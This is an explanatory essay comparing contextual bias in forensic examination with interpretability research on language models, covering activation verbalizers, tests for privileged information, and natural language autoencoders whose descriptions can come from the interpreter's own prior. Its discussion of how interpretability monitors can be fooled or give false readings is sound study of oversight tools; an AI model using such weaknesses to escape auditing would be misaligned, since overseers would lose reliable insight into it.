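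The criteria can conflict. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement in an invented abuse case. The file contained a video of the child's police interview, a transcript of it and the suspect's statement. Nineteen would read the transcript first, then watch the video and then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would watch the video before reading the transcript, and would also leave the suspect's statement until last. Those who put the video first regarded it as the original and most accurate evidence, while some of the others worried that the child's visible emotion would sway them. Both views are reasonable, because the same recording can be both the most objective and the most biasing item in a file, and LSU-E does not specify which criterion should count for more.

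Dror and Kukucka want investigators to form an impression of a crime scene before they hear anything about the case, but a 2026 review, *Decision-making at the crime scene*, found it unclear how anyone could do this in practice.

### When the evidence comes first

*Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (Dror, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the order in which people see autopsy photographs and background information affects their conclusions. The researchers surveyed 252 members of a US organisation of medical examiners, though many left questions blank. All participants received the same autopsy photographs from four deaths, each from a single gunshot. They also received a written history and photographs of the scene, prepared to suggest either suicide or homicide. Some participants saw the autopsy photographs before this background and others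 saw them after it, and everyone gave a conclusion at both stages.

The background largely determined the final answers, whichever came first. The table counts the final decisions of suicide or homicide across all four cases.

| What the background suggested | Autopsy first | Background first |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 94 suicide, 5 homicide | 59 suicide, 20 homicide |
| Homicide | 6 suicide, 99 homicide | 4 suicide, 82 homicide |

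When the background suggested suicide, 95% of these decisions agreed with it if participants had seen the autopsy photographs first, compared with 75% if they had seen the photographs second. The order that LSU-E recommends therefore did not make final conclusions less dependent on context, and in this half of the experiment it seems to have made them more dependent. People may have given more weight to whatever they saw last. The difference is hard to interpret precisely because each participant judged several cases and many answers were missing.

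The pathologists may have been right to follow the background information. A pathologist often cannot tell from photographs of a bullet wound who fired the gun, and so needs to know the circumstances. The experiment also omitted LSU's limit on later changes, which might have restrained the pathologists.

The order did show how much the background mattered. When the background came second, the distribution of answers shifted by 45.4% on average, compared with 16.3% when the autopsy photographs came second. These are net shifts, so they miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out. A reader who has both the initial and final conclusions can tell that much of the final one came from the background, even if the sequence did nothing to weaken its influence.

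### Blind verification

In blind verification, a third person must give the evidence to a second examiner without the first examiner's conclusion, notes or markings. The second examiner repeats the whole examination and records a result before anyone compares the two results. If a laboratory verifies only matches, the second examiner can infer what the first concluded, so the laboratory must also send some of its other results for verification.

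In a 2020 study, Mattijssen and colleagues compared blind and non-blind verification of bullets and cartridge cases in real European casework. According to a summary for defence lawyers by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, examiners disagreed on 42.3% of conclusions when the second examiner did not know the first result, and on 12.5% when they did. The odds of disagreement were about five times as high with blind verification (0.73 to 1, against 0.14 to 1).

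*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes what it calls the only empirical study of verification in firearms work. The study is good evidence that knowing the first examiner's result makes the second examiner less likely to disagree. The paper reports that this effect was larger when the first examiner had a higher professional status than the second, which suggests deference.

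The extra disagreements under blind verification do not show that it makes conclusions more accurate, because nobody knew which gun had fired the bullets. Some may have exposed errors, while others may have been ordinary inconsistency between two competent people. The disagreements were about the strength of the evidence, so some may have been a matter of degree. The laboratory also has to resolve them, and a higher-status examiner's conclusion had about 2.5 times the odds of becoming the final one. If rank decides the outcome, a laboratory can lose much of the benefit of the blind examination.

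Scurich and Albright also discuss a 2023 proficiency test with known answers. Examiners compared four bullets with samples from one gun, which had fired none of the four. One bullet came from an obviously different type of gun, but for the other three, 19.2% of the answers were false matches. One examiner who made this mistake said that a colleague who knew his conclusion had verified it without further discussion.

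In real casework in Rhode Island, three examiners matched cartridge cases fired by different types of gun. Scientific American reports that some of the marks had rounded corners and others square ones, which should have ruled out a match at once. The examiners had concentrated on the few markings that lined up, and non-blind verification made the problem worse.

Blinding would not have removed every cause of these errors. Some participants in the 2023 test assumed that at least one bullet had to match, and a blind verifier could easily make the same assumption. Dror, Thompson and colleagues treat expectations from experience as a separate source of bias from case information, and withholding a colleague's conclusion does not remove those expectations.

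Difficult evidence can also mislead two people independently. Suppose half of all comparisons are easy, with no errors, and examiners get 40% of the difficult half wrong, for an overall error rate of 20%. Two blind examiners would both be wrong in 8% of comparisons, rather than the 4% obtained by multiplying their overall error rates, because all their errors fall on the same difficult half.

Measuring how much verification helps requires test cases that have known answers and that examiners cannot tell from real ones. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Houston Forensic Science Center already slips fake evidence into its ordinary work to test its examiners. This is difficult, partly because real evidence is often in such poor condition that it is hard to imitate. A laboratory could use the same method to compare blind with non-blind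 verification.

### Evidence line-ups

An evidence line-up works like an eyewitness line-up. Someone who knows the case shuffles the suspect's sample with fillers, which are samples from people who cannot be the source. The examiner then decides whether any of the samples matches the trace. Because the examiner doesn't know which sample is the suspect's, a hint that the suspect is guilty can't bias the choice toward that sample. If the examiner picks a filler, the laboratory knows immediately that the examiner made an error, whereas it rarely finds out about errors in ordinary casework.

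In *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025) tested line-ups with 347 undergraduates and then with 105 forensic science students. After a short training video, each student judged eight latent prints, four of which matched the suspect's print. Some students compared each latent print with the suspect's print alone, and others compared it with the suspect's print and three similar-looking fillers. Students who picked a filler were told that it belonged to an innocent person.

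| | Undergraduates: suspect alone | Undergraduates: with fillers | Forensic students: suspect alone | Forensic students: with fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the suspect, correctly | 67.7% | 38.5% | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Matched an innocent suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| Matched a filler when the suspect was innocent | – | 60.1% | – | 53.1% |
| Found no match, correctly | 64.3% | 26.7% | 70.1% | 37.2% |

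Line-ups greatly reduced false matches to innocent suspects but did not make the undergraduates more careful. When the suspect was innocent, those given fillers declared a match to someone 73% of the time, about twice as often as those who saw only the suspect's print. Most of these false matches were to fillers, so they could do no harm. Even if the errors had been spread evenly over the four prints, the innocent suspect would have been matched only about 18% of the time.

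A match to the suspect was therefore stronger evidence when it came from a line-up. Dividing the rate of correct matches by the rate of false ones gives a likelihood ratio of 2.9 for undergraduates given fillers and 1.9 for those without. Among the undergraduates' most confident matches to suspects, 92.6% were correct with fillers and 75.3% without. But a finding of no match became weaker evidence of innocence, as its likelihood ratio fell from 2.0 to 1.3. A line-up protects some innocent suspects from a false match but makes it harder to clear others.

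Rath and colleagues had expected the feedback to reduce overconfidence. Instead, when students with fillers declared a match, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 28 percentage points in both experiments. For students without fillers, confidence was close to accuracy or slightly below it. Eight judgments may be too few to learn from, and a programming error gave the groups slightly different instructions for rating their confidence. Unlike professionals, the students could not answer "inconclusive".

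Nobody gave these students misleading information about the suspect, so the experiments do not test whether line-ups protect against contextual bias. A small experiment that Larry Miller published in 1984 comes closer to testing this. As Krane and colleagues describe it, he gave three forged cheques to 12 people trained in document examination, four of whom worked as qualified examiners. Six received biasing information and handwriting from one suspect. The other six received handwriting from three suspects and no biasing information. None of the suspects had written the signatures. Four people in the first group wrongly identified a suspect, and nobody in the second group did.

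If the conditions had made no difference, all four errors would have occurred in the first group about one time in 33. The result is striking for such a small experiment, but Miller changed two things at once, so the second group may have done better because of the extra samples, the lack of background information, or both.

### The dispute over context

Opponents of blinding argue, with some justification, that background information makes examiners more accurate. The police usually have reasons for suspecting someone, and a suspect who has confessed is more likely to have left the print than one with a solid alibi. An examiner who takes the confession into account may well be right more often.

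William Thompson, a criminologist who co-wrote the 2008 and 2015 proposals, answered with a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain events through their probabilities. He used it to examine what happens when irrelevant information lowers an examiner's threshold, the degree of similarity required to declare a match. Albright and colleagues report that he found a lower threshold can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

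An invented example shows how both sides can be right. An examiner makes 1,000 comparisons, and the suspect is the source in half of them.

| | Strict threshold | Lowered threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches (of 500) | 400 | 450 |
| False matches (of 500) | 5 | 25 |
| Correct conclusions (of 1,000) | 895 | 925 |
| Likelihood ratio of a declared match | 80 | 18 |

With the lower threshold, the examiner is right more often overall but wrongly matches five times as many innocent suspects. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a false match is than a missed one, and criminal law treats convicting the innocent as much worse. If the court relies on tests in which the examiner used the strict threshold, it will also think the match multiplies the odds by 80 when the true figure is 18, and it will then count the confession as well.

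Thompson's model shows that this danger exists under its assumptions. It cannot show how often case information lowers thresholds in working laboratories, or by how much. Information that favours the suspect could also raise the threshold, causing the examiner to miss true matches.

Much of the dispute is about what an examiner's task is. Knowing that clothes lay in the desert changes the probability of seeing faded fibres if the fibres came from the suspect's garment, so it affects the likelihood ratio. A confession changes only the prior odds that the suspect was involved. It is therefore irrelevant if the examiner's task is to report the strength of the physical evidence, but relevant if the task is to say who left the trace, even though it may also bias how the examiner reads the evidence.

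Which information counts as relevant also varies between disciplines. Quigley-McBride and colleagues note that the type of crime is very relevant to a bloodstain pattern analyst but not to a fingerprint examiner. Even within forensic pathology, it can be hard to decide what is relevant. In 2021, Dror and other researchers reported that non-medical information had changed decisions about whether an injured child's death was an accident or a homicide, and they treated that information as irrelevant. In the gunshot study a year later, Dror, Wolf and colleagues wrote that relevant context is often necessary to determine how someone died. They recommend that pathologists document what they knew and when they learned it. An autopsy report has room for this, but a US death certificate has only a checkbox for suicide, homicide or accident, with no space to explain how much of the conclusion came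 from examining the body.

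## Experiments in which the interpreter and the target know different things

A pathologist can record a conclusion before reading the police account, so that others can later see how much the account mattered. An interpreter cannot set aside its parametric knowledge in this way. Researchers can instead pair it with a target that has learned different facts, ask the interpreter about those facts, and check whether its answers match what the target learned or what the interpreter already knew. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with verbalizers, the interpreters that take activations directly as input.

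The researchers were looking for privileged information, meaning information about a model that someone can get by inspecting its internal states but not by prompting it. Suppose a target is given a sentence about someone called Alice, and a verbalizer outputs her home country. The country may have been in the target's activations, or the verbalizer may have supplied it from memory, as Patchscopes could with the capital of France. In that case, the researchers have learned only what text the target was given, which they already knew.

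### A baseline with no activations

Li and colleagues first examined the tasks that earlier work had used to evaluate verbalizers. In each task, the target reads a short text and the verbalizer answers a factual question about something the text mentions. For example, the text mentions the New Zealand fifty-cent coin and the verbalizer has to name the official currency. In other tasks, it has to name the sport an athlete plays, the company that made a product or the constellation a star belongs to.

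They tested Patchscopes, a verbalizer that needs no training, and one trained with latent interpretation tuning (LIT), the method behind LatentQA. The target and the verbalizer were the same 8-billion-parameter model, apart from LIT's extra training. As a text-only baseline, they gave the original model the text and the question but no activations. If the verbalizers were drawing on privileged information, they should have beaten this baseline.

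Neither LIT nor Patchscopes beat the baseline on average. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the baseline both averaged 0.64 across six tasks, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. Results varied by task. On Llama, LIT was better at identifying athletes' sports and positions, while the baseline was better at identifying the country a food comes from.

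The Patchscopes figure is also unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the same test with the computations in a different order, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49. Patchscopes scored poorly even though the scoring rules favoured it. It produced 32 outputs per activation, one for each layer of the verbalizer, and any one of them could supply the right answer.

This result is better evidence about the tasks than about the verbalizers. LIT may have used privileged information on some questions, but a high score on these tasks cannot show that it did, because a model can earn the same score by reading the text.

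### Rebuilding the text from the activations

LIT never received the text, so it is unclear how it could match a model that did. One possible explanation is that the activations preserve the text well enough for the verbalizer to recover it. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a separate model, an inverter, on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from the activations at layer 15, roughly halfway through Llama.

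The inverter reproduced texts almost word for word when it received the activations of every token, as LIT does. When it received only the last token's activation, as in Patchscopes, it recovered the outline but got the details wrong. For example, it turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Apparently the activation indicated a team, a stadium and a year, and the inverter confabulated a more famous stadium, as one would expect if it relied on a prior.

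An ordinary Llama model then answered the original questions from the reconstructed texts, without any activations. With the near-perfect reconstructions it again averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. With the poor ones it roughly matched Patchscopes on half the tasks. So a verbalizer could succeed by recovering the text and answering from memory, though this does not prove that LIT works that way. To find out, the researchers needed questions that the verbalizer could not answer from the text and its own memory.

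### Mohammad Aziz and Gravos Brixuna

PersonaQA is a collection of 72 invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person. Li and colleagues trained the target models on these texts, but not the verbalizers.

The collection has three versions. In the ordinary version, the attributes fit stereotypes about the person's name. The shuffled version keeps the names but reassigns the attributes among them. In the fantasy version, everything is made up, including the names. Mohammad Aziz therefore has no exact counterpart there, so the table uses Gravos Brixuna instead.

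| | Ordinary | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mohammad Aziz | Mohammad Aziz | Gravos Brixuna |
| Country | Pakistan | France | Veloria |
| Favourite sport | Cricket | Skiing | Zephyrball |
| Favourite board game | Scrabble | Ticket to Ride | Lexical Read |
| LIT's accuracy on country, all 72 people | 72% | 3% | 0% |
| Text-only accuracy on country | 36% | 2% | 0% |

The researchers ran the target on "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and collected the activations. They then had the verbalizer complete the phrase "The country of origin for", with the activations in place of the name.

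In the ordinary version, LIT named the right country twice as often as the text-only baseline, but the shuffled version shows why this isn't good evidence of privileged information. There the target had trained on 500 texts in which Aziz was French, yet LIT gave the shuffled country only 3% of the time. When Li and colleagues marked LIT's answers against the original, stereotyped countries instead, 94% were correct, so LIT would almost certainly have answered "Pakistan" for Aziz.

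Other attributes showed the same pattern less strongly. For the shuffled target, LIT matched the stereotyped music genre 49% of the time and the shuffled one 6% of the time. For board games, the figures were 42% and 1%. LIT probably beat the baseline in the ordinary version partly because it had learned to answer concisely. An answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, and the baseline tended to ramble.

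LIT gave the stereotyped country more often for the target that had learned the shuffled facts (94%) than for the target that had learned the stereotypes (72%). The reason is unclear, but a verbalizer that was reading the targets' beliefs would have given it more often for the one that had learned the stereotypes.

Patchscopes seemed to do better on the shuffled facts, with 24% of sports and 27% of board games correct. But it had 32 attempts at each question, and the number of well-known sports is limited. When the researchers gave a text-only model 32 attempts, it got 19% of each right.

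In the fantasy version, both verbalizers scored zero on all six attributes. The target had learned the facts fairly well. When prompted directly, it recalled 86% of the countries and between 50% and 92% for each of the other attributes, while an untrained Llama recalled none.

### What a failure to read can mean

The zeros are the most striking result, but they are weaker evidence of a prior than they look. A verbalizer that was never trained on the word "Veloria" would have to spell it out from the activations. Its prior for that answer is close to zero, so even strong evidence in the activations might not be enough. The shuffled version avoids this problem because every language model can write "France".

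In both versions, however, the fact may have been missing from the activations the verbalizer received. A model can store a man's favourite board game in its weights without retrieving it every time it processes his name, and "My name is Gravos Brixuna" does little to prompt that retrieval. Layer depth may matter too. Li and colleagues averaged their scores over the first 15 of Llama's 32 layers, following earlier work. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, compared several trained verbalizers on the instruction-tuned version of the same model and found that they worked best at layers 27 to 31. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) also reports the strongest results in the middle-to-late layers of a smaller model. These later tests mostly measured how well a verbalizer recovers a text's content, so they do not prove that the biographies would have been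 readable in late layers.

A further experiment in Li and colleagues' appendix suggests that some of the target's knowledge does become readable there. They gave the target a person's shuffled attributes, ended the prompt with "Their name is", and asked a verbalizer for the name. The verbalizer had learned the unshuffled facts, so it knew the names but associated them with other attributes. When the target had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizer produced part of the right name 3% of the time at layer 20 and 14% at layers 30 and 31. It never did so when the target had not learned them, so its answers depended on what the target knew. The target was about to write the first name, which explains why the name appeared more often at the later layers and why the verbalizer never gave a full name.

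Scoring can also make a partial success look like a failure. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* points out that an oracle may give the correct word a substantial probability, or name something close to it, without writing the word. A test that looks for an exact word scores both cases as zero.

Li and colleagues tried to check whether the facts were in the activations by using a linear probe, a simple classifier that has no world knowledge and can predict answers only from the activations. They built a larger fantasy dataset with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, then trained the probe on layer-15 activations for 160 of the people and tested it on the other 40. They also tested a LIT verbalizer first trained on the fantasy biographies.

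Averaged over the six attributes, the probe was right 25% of the time and LIT 24%. Guessing among ten equally common answers would be right 10% of the time. Either the activations contained little information about these people, or the probe was too weak to find what was there, which is quite possible with 160 examples and 4,096 numbers per activation. The probe's result therefore does not show that LIT missed information in the activations.

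### Answers about facts the target never learned

The last experiment avoids this difficulty. Li and colleagues used the verbalizer that had learned the fantasy facts, but took the activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on them. No layer of this target could contain the favourite sport of Gravos Brixuna, so a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero.

| Target learned the fantasy facts | Verbalizer learned them | LIT, average accuracy | Patchscopes, average accuracy |
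|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 24% | 35% |
| No | Yes | 27% | 37% |

The verbalizers were right about as often when the target had not learned the facts as when it had. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list, particularly for Patchscopes, which made many attempts. But even a guess from that list depends on the verbalizer's training, since an ordinary verbalizer never outputs "Zephyrball". Either way, the fantasy facts cannot have come from a target that had not learned them. This makes the experiment the paper's clearest evidence that a verbalizer's answers can come from its own prior.

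It also shows that a correct answer here is weak evidence of what the target knows. Averaged over the six attributes, LIT gave the right answer 24% of the time when the target had learned the facts and 27% of the time when it hadn't, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.9. The 24% comes from people whom the verbalizer had not studied, so the two conditions are not perfectly matched and the ratio is only a rough estimate.

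Context could mislead the same verbalizers. For the text about the New Zealand coin, Li and colleagues added to the question a claim that the currency must be the shekel, and LIT's answer was that it was "indeed the Shekel". A more tentative suggestion of the forint did not mislead it. Across all six tasks, such false suggestions lowered LIT's accuracy considerably.

All of these experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and nearly all of them used short factual questions. Other verbalizers have done better. Karvonen and colleagues report that their activation oracles, which train on a wider mix of tasks than LIT, recovered biographical facts that researchers had trained into a target and that were absent from its input. An oracle also identified the subject of a model's training, risky financial advice, from the difference between the model's activations on a harmless prompt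 before and after that training. So verbalizers can convey privileged information, but Li and colleagues show that even many correct answers do not establish that they have done so.

### Can a model explain itself better than another can?

Choosing an interpreter unlike the target, to keep the interpreter's own knowledge from getting in the way, may make it worse at reading the target's activations. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to verbalize Llama's activations, it averaged about 8% on the standard tasks, compared with 64% for Llama reading its own. They acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate.

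Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, argue that similarity between the interpreter and the target is an advantage. Their privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. Strictly, the interpreter is a fine-tuned copy of the target, because training changes the interpreter's weights but not the target's.

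They first trained several models to describe SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B, using existing machine-written labels as the correct answers. A language model judged how closely each description matched the label. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own features, and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B scored 70. The gap was much wider when the models described whole activations, a kind of input absent from their training. On a simulation score like the one OpenAI introduced, Llama 3.1 8B got 50 and Qwen3 8B got 21. Even the larger Llama 3.1 70B scored at most 34 on the same test.

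Scoring a model's descriptions against machine-written labels partly measures its agreement with the interpreter that wrote the labels. In a check of 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero, the researchers blamed the original label in more than 40 cases and the trained model's own mistakes in about 27. For example, a feature labeled "technical terms" was active on phrases such as "rather than", and the trained model had correctly described it as comparisons and contrasts.

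In two other tasks, the correct answers came from experiments on the target, not from labels. For activation patching, the researchers ran the target on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced one activation with the corresponding one from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded the effect on the output, which the interpreter had to predict. In the other task, the target answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, and the interpreter had to predict its answer without the hint. When Qwen was the target, Qwen's predictions matched its answers exactly 83% of the time, compared with 58% for Llama's predictions. When Llama was the target, Llama scored 64% and Qwen 57%.

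In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reply that the advantage "follows from the architecture". A model already computes in its own activation space, so an activation from that space is in a format it already uses, while another model first has to learn a translation. On this view, a model can explain its own activations well without any special faculty for observing itself.

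Li, Guo and colleagues' results largely support this reply. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with nearly the same activations, described Llama 3.1's features as well as Llama 3.1 did. The 70-billion-parameter model's score on whole activations rose from 13 to 34 after the researchers trained a mapping between the two activation spaces. They too conclude that similar activations lead to better explanations.

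But translation can't explain everything. The hint task involves no activations at all, only text, and each model still predicted itself better. In the patching task, the researchers also trained interpreters without the activation:

| Target | Same model, with the activation | Same model, without it | Other model, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 64.0% | 59.9% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 45.2% | 41.7% |

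The figures count predictions that were exactly right. A copy of the target that never received the activation still beat a different model that did. Removing the activation reduced Qwen's lead from 10 points to 6, so more than half of the lead did not depend on reading the activation. A copy of the target has much the same weights and can often predict what the target will do by working through the sentence. On a looser measure, predicting only whether the output would change, the different model did slightly better than the copy without the activation when Llama was the target.

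Singh and colleagues found a similar weakness in experiments where models predict labels derived from their own hidden states. For two large models, simple classifiers given only the initial word representations of two names matched or beat the models' predictions of how strongly they held competing beliefs. The models may have used their internal states, but, as with Li and colleagues' text-only baseline, equally accurate predictions were possible without them.

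### Holding the text fixed and changing the target

Researchers therefore face a trade-off when they choose an interpreter. A close copy of the target reads its activations more easily, but it can also answer many questions correctly without reading them, because it has the same knowledge. Guesses are easier to recognise when the interpreter has different knowledge, but such a model usually reads the activations less well. Self-prediction is useful to someone who only wants to know what the target will do, but it is a problem for an auditor looking for something that training has changed in the target, because a copy of the original model will tend to describe the original.

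Better translation between models may weaken one side of the dilemma. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B to reconstruct text from Llama 3.1 8B's activations, and a separate model then answered questions from the reconstruction. Qwen's reconstructions scored 0.62, compared with 0.61 for Llama's own. But the questions were about the text Llama had read, so the scores do not measure access to privileged information.

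A more direct approach is to keep the interpreter and the text the same and change only the target. If the answer changes with the target, neither the text nor the interpreter's knowledge can account for the difference. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies this test to natural language autoencoders, a kind of verbalizer that learns by turning activations into text and back. The targets were copies of the same base model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The verbalizer was trained only on the base model. When three such targets processed an identical prompt, the verbalizer named each target's own secret word at 12% to 25% of the prompt's positions.

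This test should also count wrong answers. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of copies of one model that had a different secret word. "Song" was another common wrong guess, but most other words rarely appeared in descriptions of copies with a different secret. A verbalizer that guesses "book" this often will look accurate on the target whose secret is "book". But even if every description of that target mentioned the word, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 divided by 0.4, or 2.5.

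## Experiments that change the interpreter's training

If a verbalizer often guesses "book" regardless of the target's secret, something in its training probably caused this bias. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are well suited to tracing such biases because their training begins with descriptions that another model wrote. Researchers can alter those descriptions, retrain the verbalizer and see what changes.

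### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an NLA as a pair of models. The verbalizer receives a single activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the original activation from those paragraphs alone. Both start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study.

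Nobody has a list of correct descriptions to train on, so the method rewards a successful round trip instead. If h is an activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstructor's output, training minimises the average squared error:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Researchers usually report this as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs h̄, whatever the description, has an FVE of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1. An FVE of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of what always outputting h̄ would give.

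The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller errors more likely. A KL penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from how it wrote at the start. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

An untrained copy of the target writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, training both models on text written by Claude Opus 4.5. Given a passage that breaks off partway, Claude lists the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer then learns to produce this list from the target's activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learns to produce the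 activation from the list. This alone brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

Claude never receives the activation, so its list is a guess about the target from the text. The researchers write that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness", because it asks Claude to imagine what a model must be thinking about. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. Claude's habit of writing short paragraphs with bold headings persists through the rest of training, so its habits of interpretation could persist too.

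### Carthage and the false summaries

Another group of researchers tested this by changing Claude's summaries. They used Anthropic's released code to train several NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, a fairly small open model, on 20,000 documents.

In the simplest experiment, the researchers added the same sentence to every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with this sentence, but it stopped entirely within the first 100 of about 780 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the summaries, for example by comparing a list of retailers to Carthage's merchant networks. The share of descriptions that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end of training, two descriptions in 1,000 mentioned Carthage, and neither praised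 it.

The likely reason is that the verbalizer has only 150 tokens for each description. A sentence about Carthage that appears in every description gives the reconstructor no information about the activation, so those tokens are better used for other words. This is good evidence that training removes irrelevant additions, but a bias that varies with the text could survive. If Claude described every cautious passage as a sign that the model suspects a trap, the phrase would help the reconstructor recognise cautious passages, and training would create no pressure to remove it even if the target suspected nothing.

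The third experiment comes closer to this. The researchers asked Claude to write summaries that were related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. They trained one NLA on these summaries and another on ordinary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims that each NLA made about 1,000 new texts.

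| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the end, the two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, yet the ordinary one made about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. The FVE would not have revealed this difference. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA's claims less plausible, so most of its remaining advantage came from the warm start.

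"Plausible" here means that a Claude model judged the claim to be true of the text. The percentages therefore measure agreement with the text, not faithfulness to the target's computation, which nobody can check directly. A model might in principle process a recipe partly as if it were about dogs, and a verbalizer that reported this would score badly. That possibility is a poor explanation for false claims about Portuguese fishing villages.

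The false summaries also contained some accurate text. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last word matters most for reconstruction. An NLA trained on that paragraph alone reached an FVE of 0.67. The NLA trained on false summaries may therefore have scored well because of a few accurate words. The researchers also tested only one target model, and a larger one might behave differently.

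### Why false words can rebuild an activation

The reconstruction error depends on a description only through what the reconstructor does with it. Imagine a verbalizer that writes "chess" whenever the text is about cooking and "cooking" whenever it is about chess. If the reconstructor learns the same swap, it will recover the activations exactly as well as before. More generally, let σ be any rule that exchanges descriptions one for one. If the verbalizer writes σ(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor undoes the exchange before reading, then

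R(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = R(z)

and the error is unchanged. Reconstruction therefore cannot determine which words go with which activations. The warm start makes that choice, and the KL penalty helps to preserve it, whether the initial words were true or false.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the same point in philosophical terms. A successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but the description can do that without being true of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw an extreme case in early runs without a warm start, where the text sometimes became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

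False words can score well if they form a private code, like the chess and cooking swap. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for such codes in small models trained on stories built from templates, where the correct content of every activation was known. All five ordinary training runs produced them. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with the verbalizer, false wording mostly stopped affecting the reconstruction, but true wording still affected it.

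Anthropic's NLAs do not seem to depend much on such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. A code that relied on unusual wording should not have survived this. A code that consistently swapped the meanings of words could survive translation, but the warm start on ordinary summaries makes such a code unlikely.

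A more common problem is that a description can score well by getting only the general topic right. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions by a released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B and replaced each with a false alternative, one at a time. The replacement made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. The test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time, but even if it missed specific claims equally often, the true share would be only about 7%. Dingeto also found that simple classifiers could recover the topic from the activation about three times as accurately as specific facts. Much of the detail was apparently missing from the activation and most likely came from the verbalizer's own prior.

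Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether an NLA can distinguish a true description from a nearly identical false one. The study used the reconstructor to turn each candidate description into an activation, then measured how close that activation came to the real one. The NLA's description of a conversation came closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It came closer than a version with a single claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

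The experiment assumes that the NLA's original description was true. Other tests suggest that most claims from released NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B are false, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, with no correct choice for the judge to make. The result still shows that a high score for matching descriptions to activations does not guarantee that the details in those descriptions are correct.

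### How often the claims are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a smaller Claude model to check the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the text that the target had read. The judge found that about 64% of claims about the theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named people, places or works and 24% of claims about details such as exact quotations. False claims were usually close to the subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a famous set of royal annals that the passage had not mentioned. An interpreter would make this kind of mistake if it recovered the topic and filled in the rest from memory.

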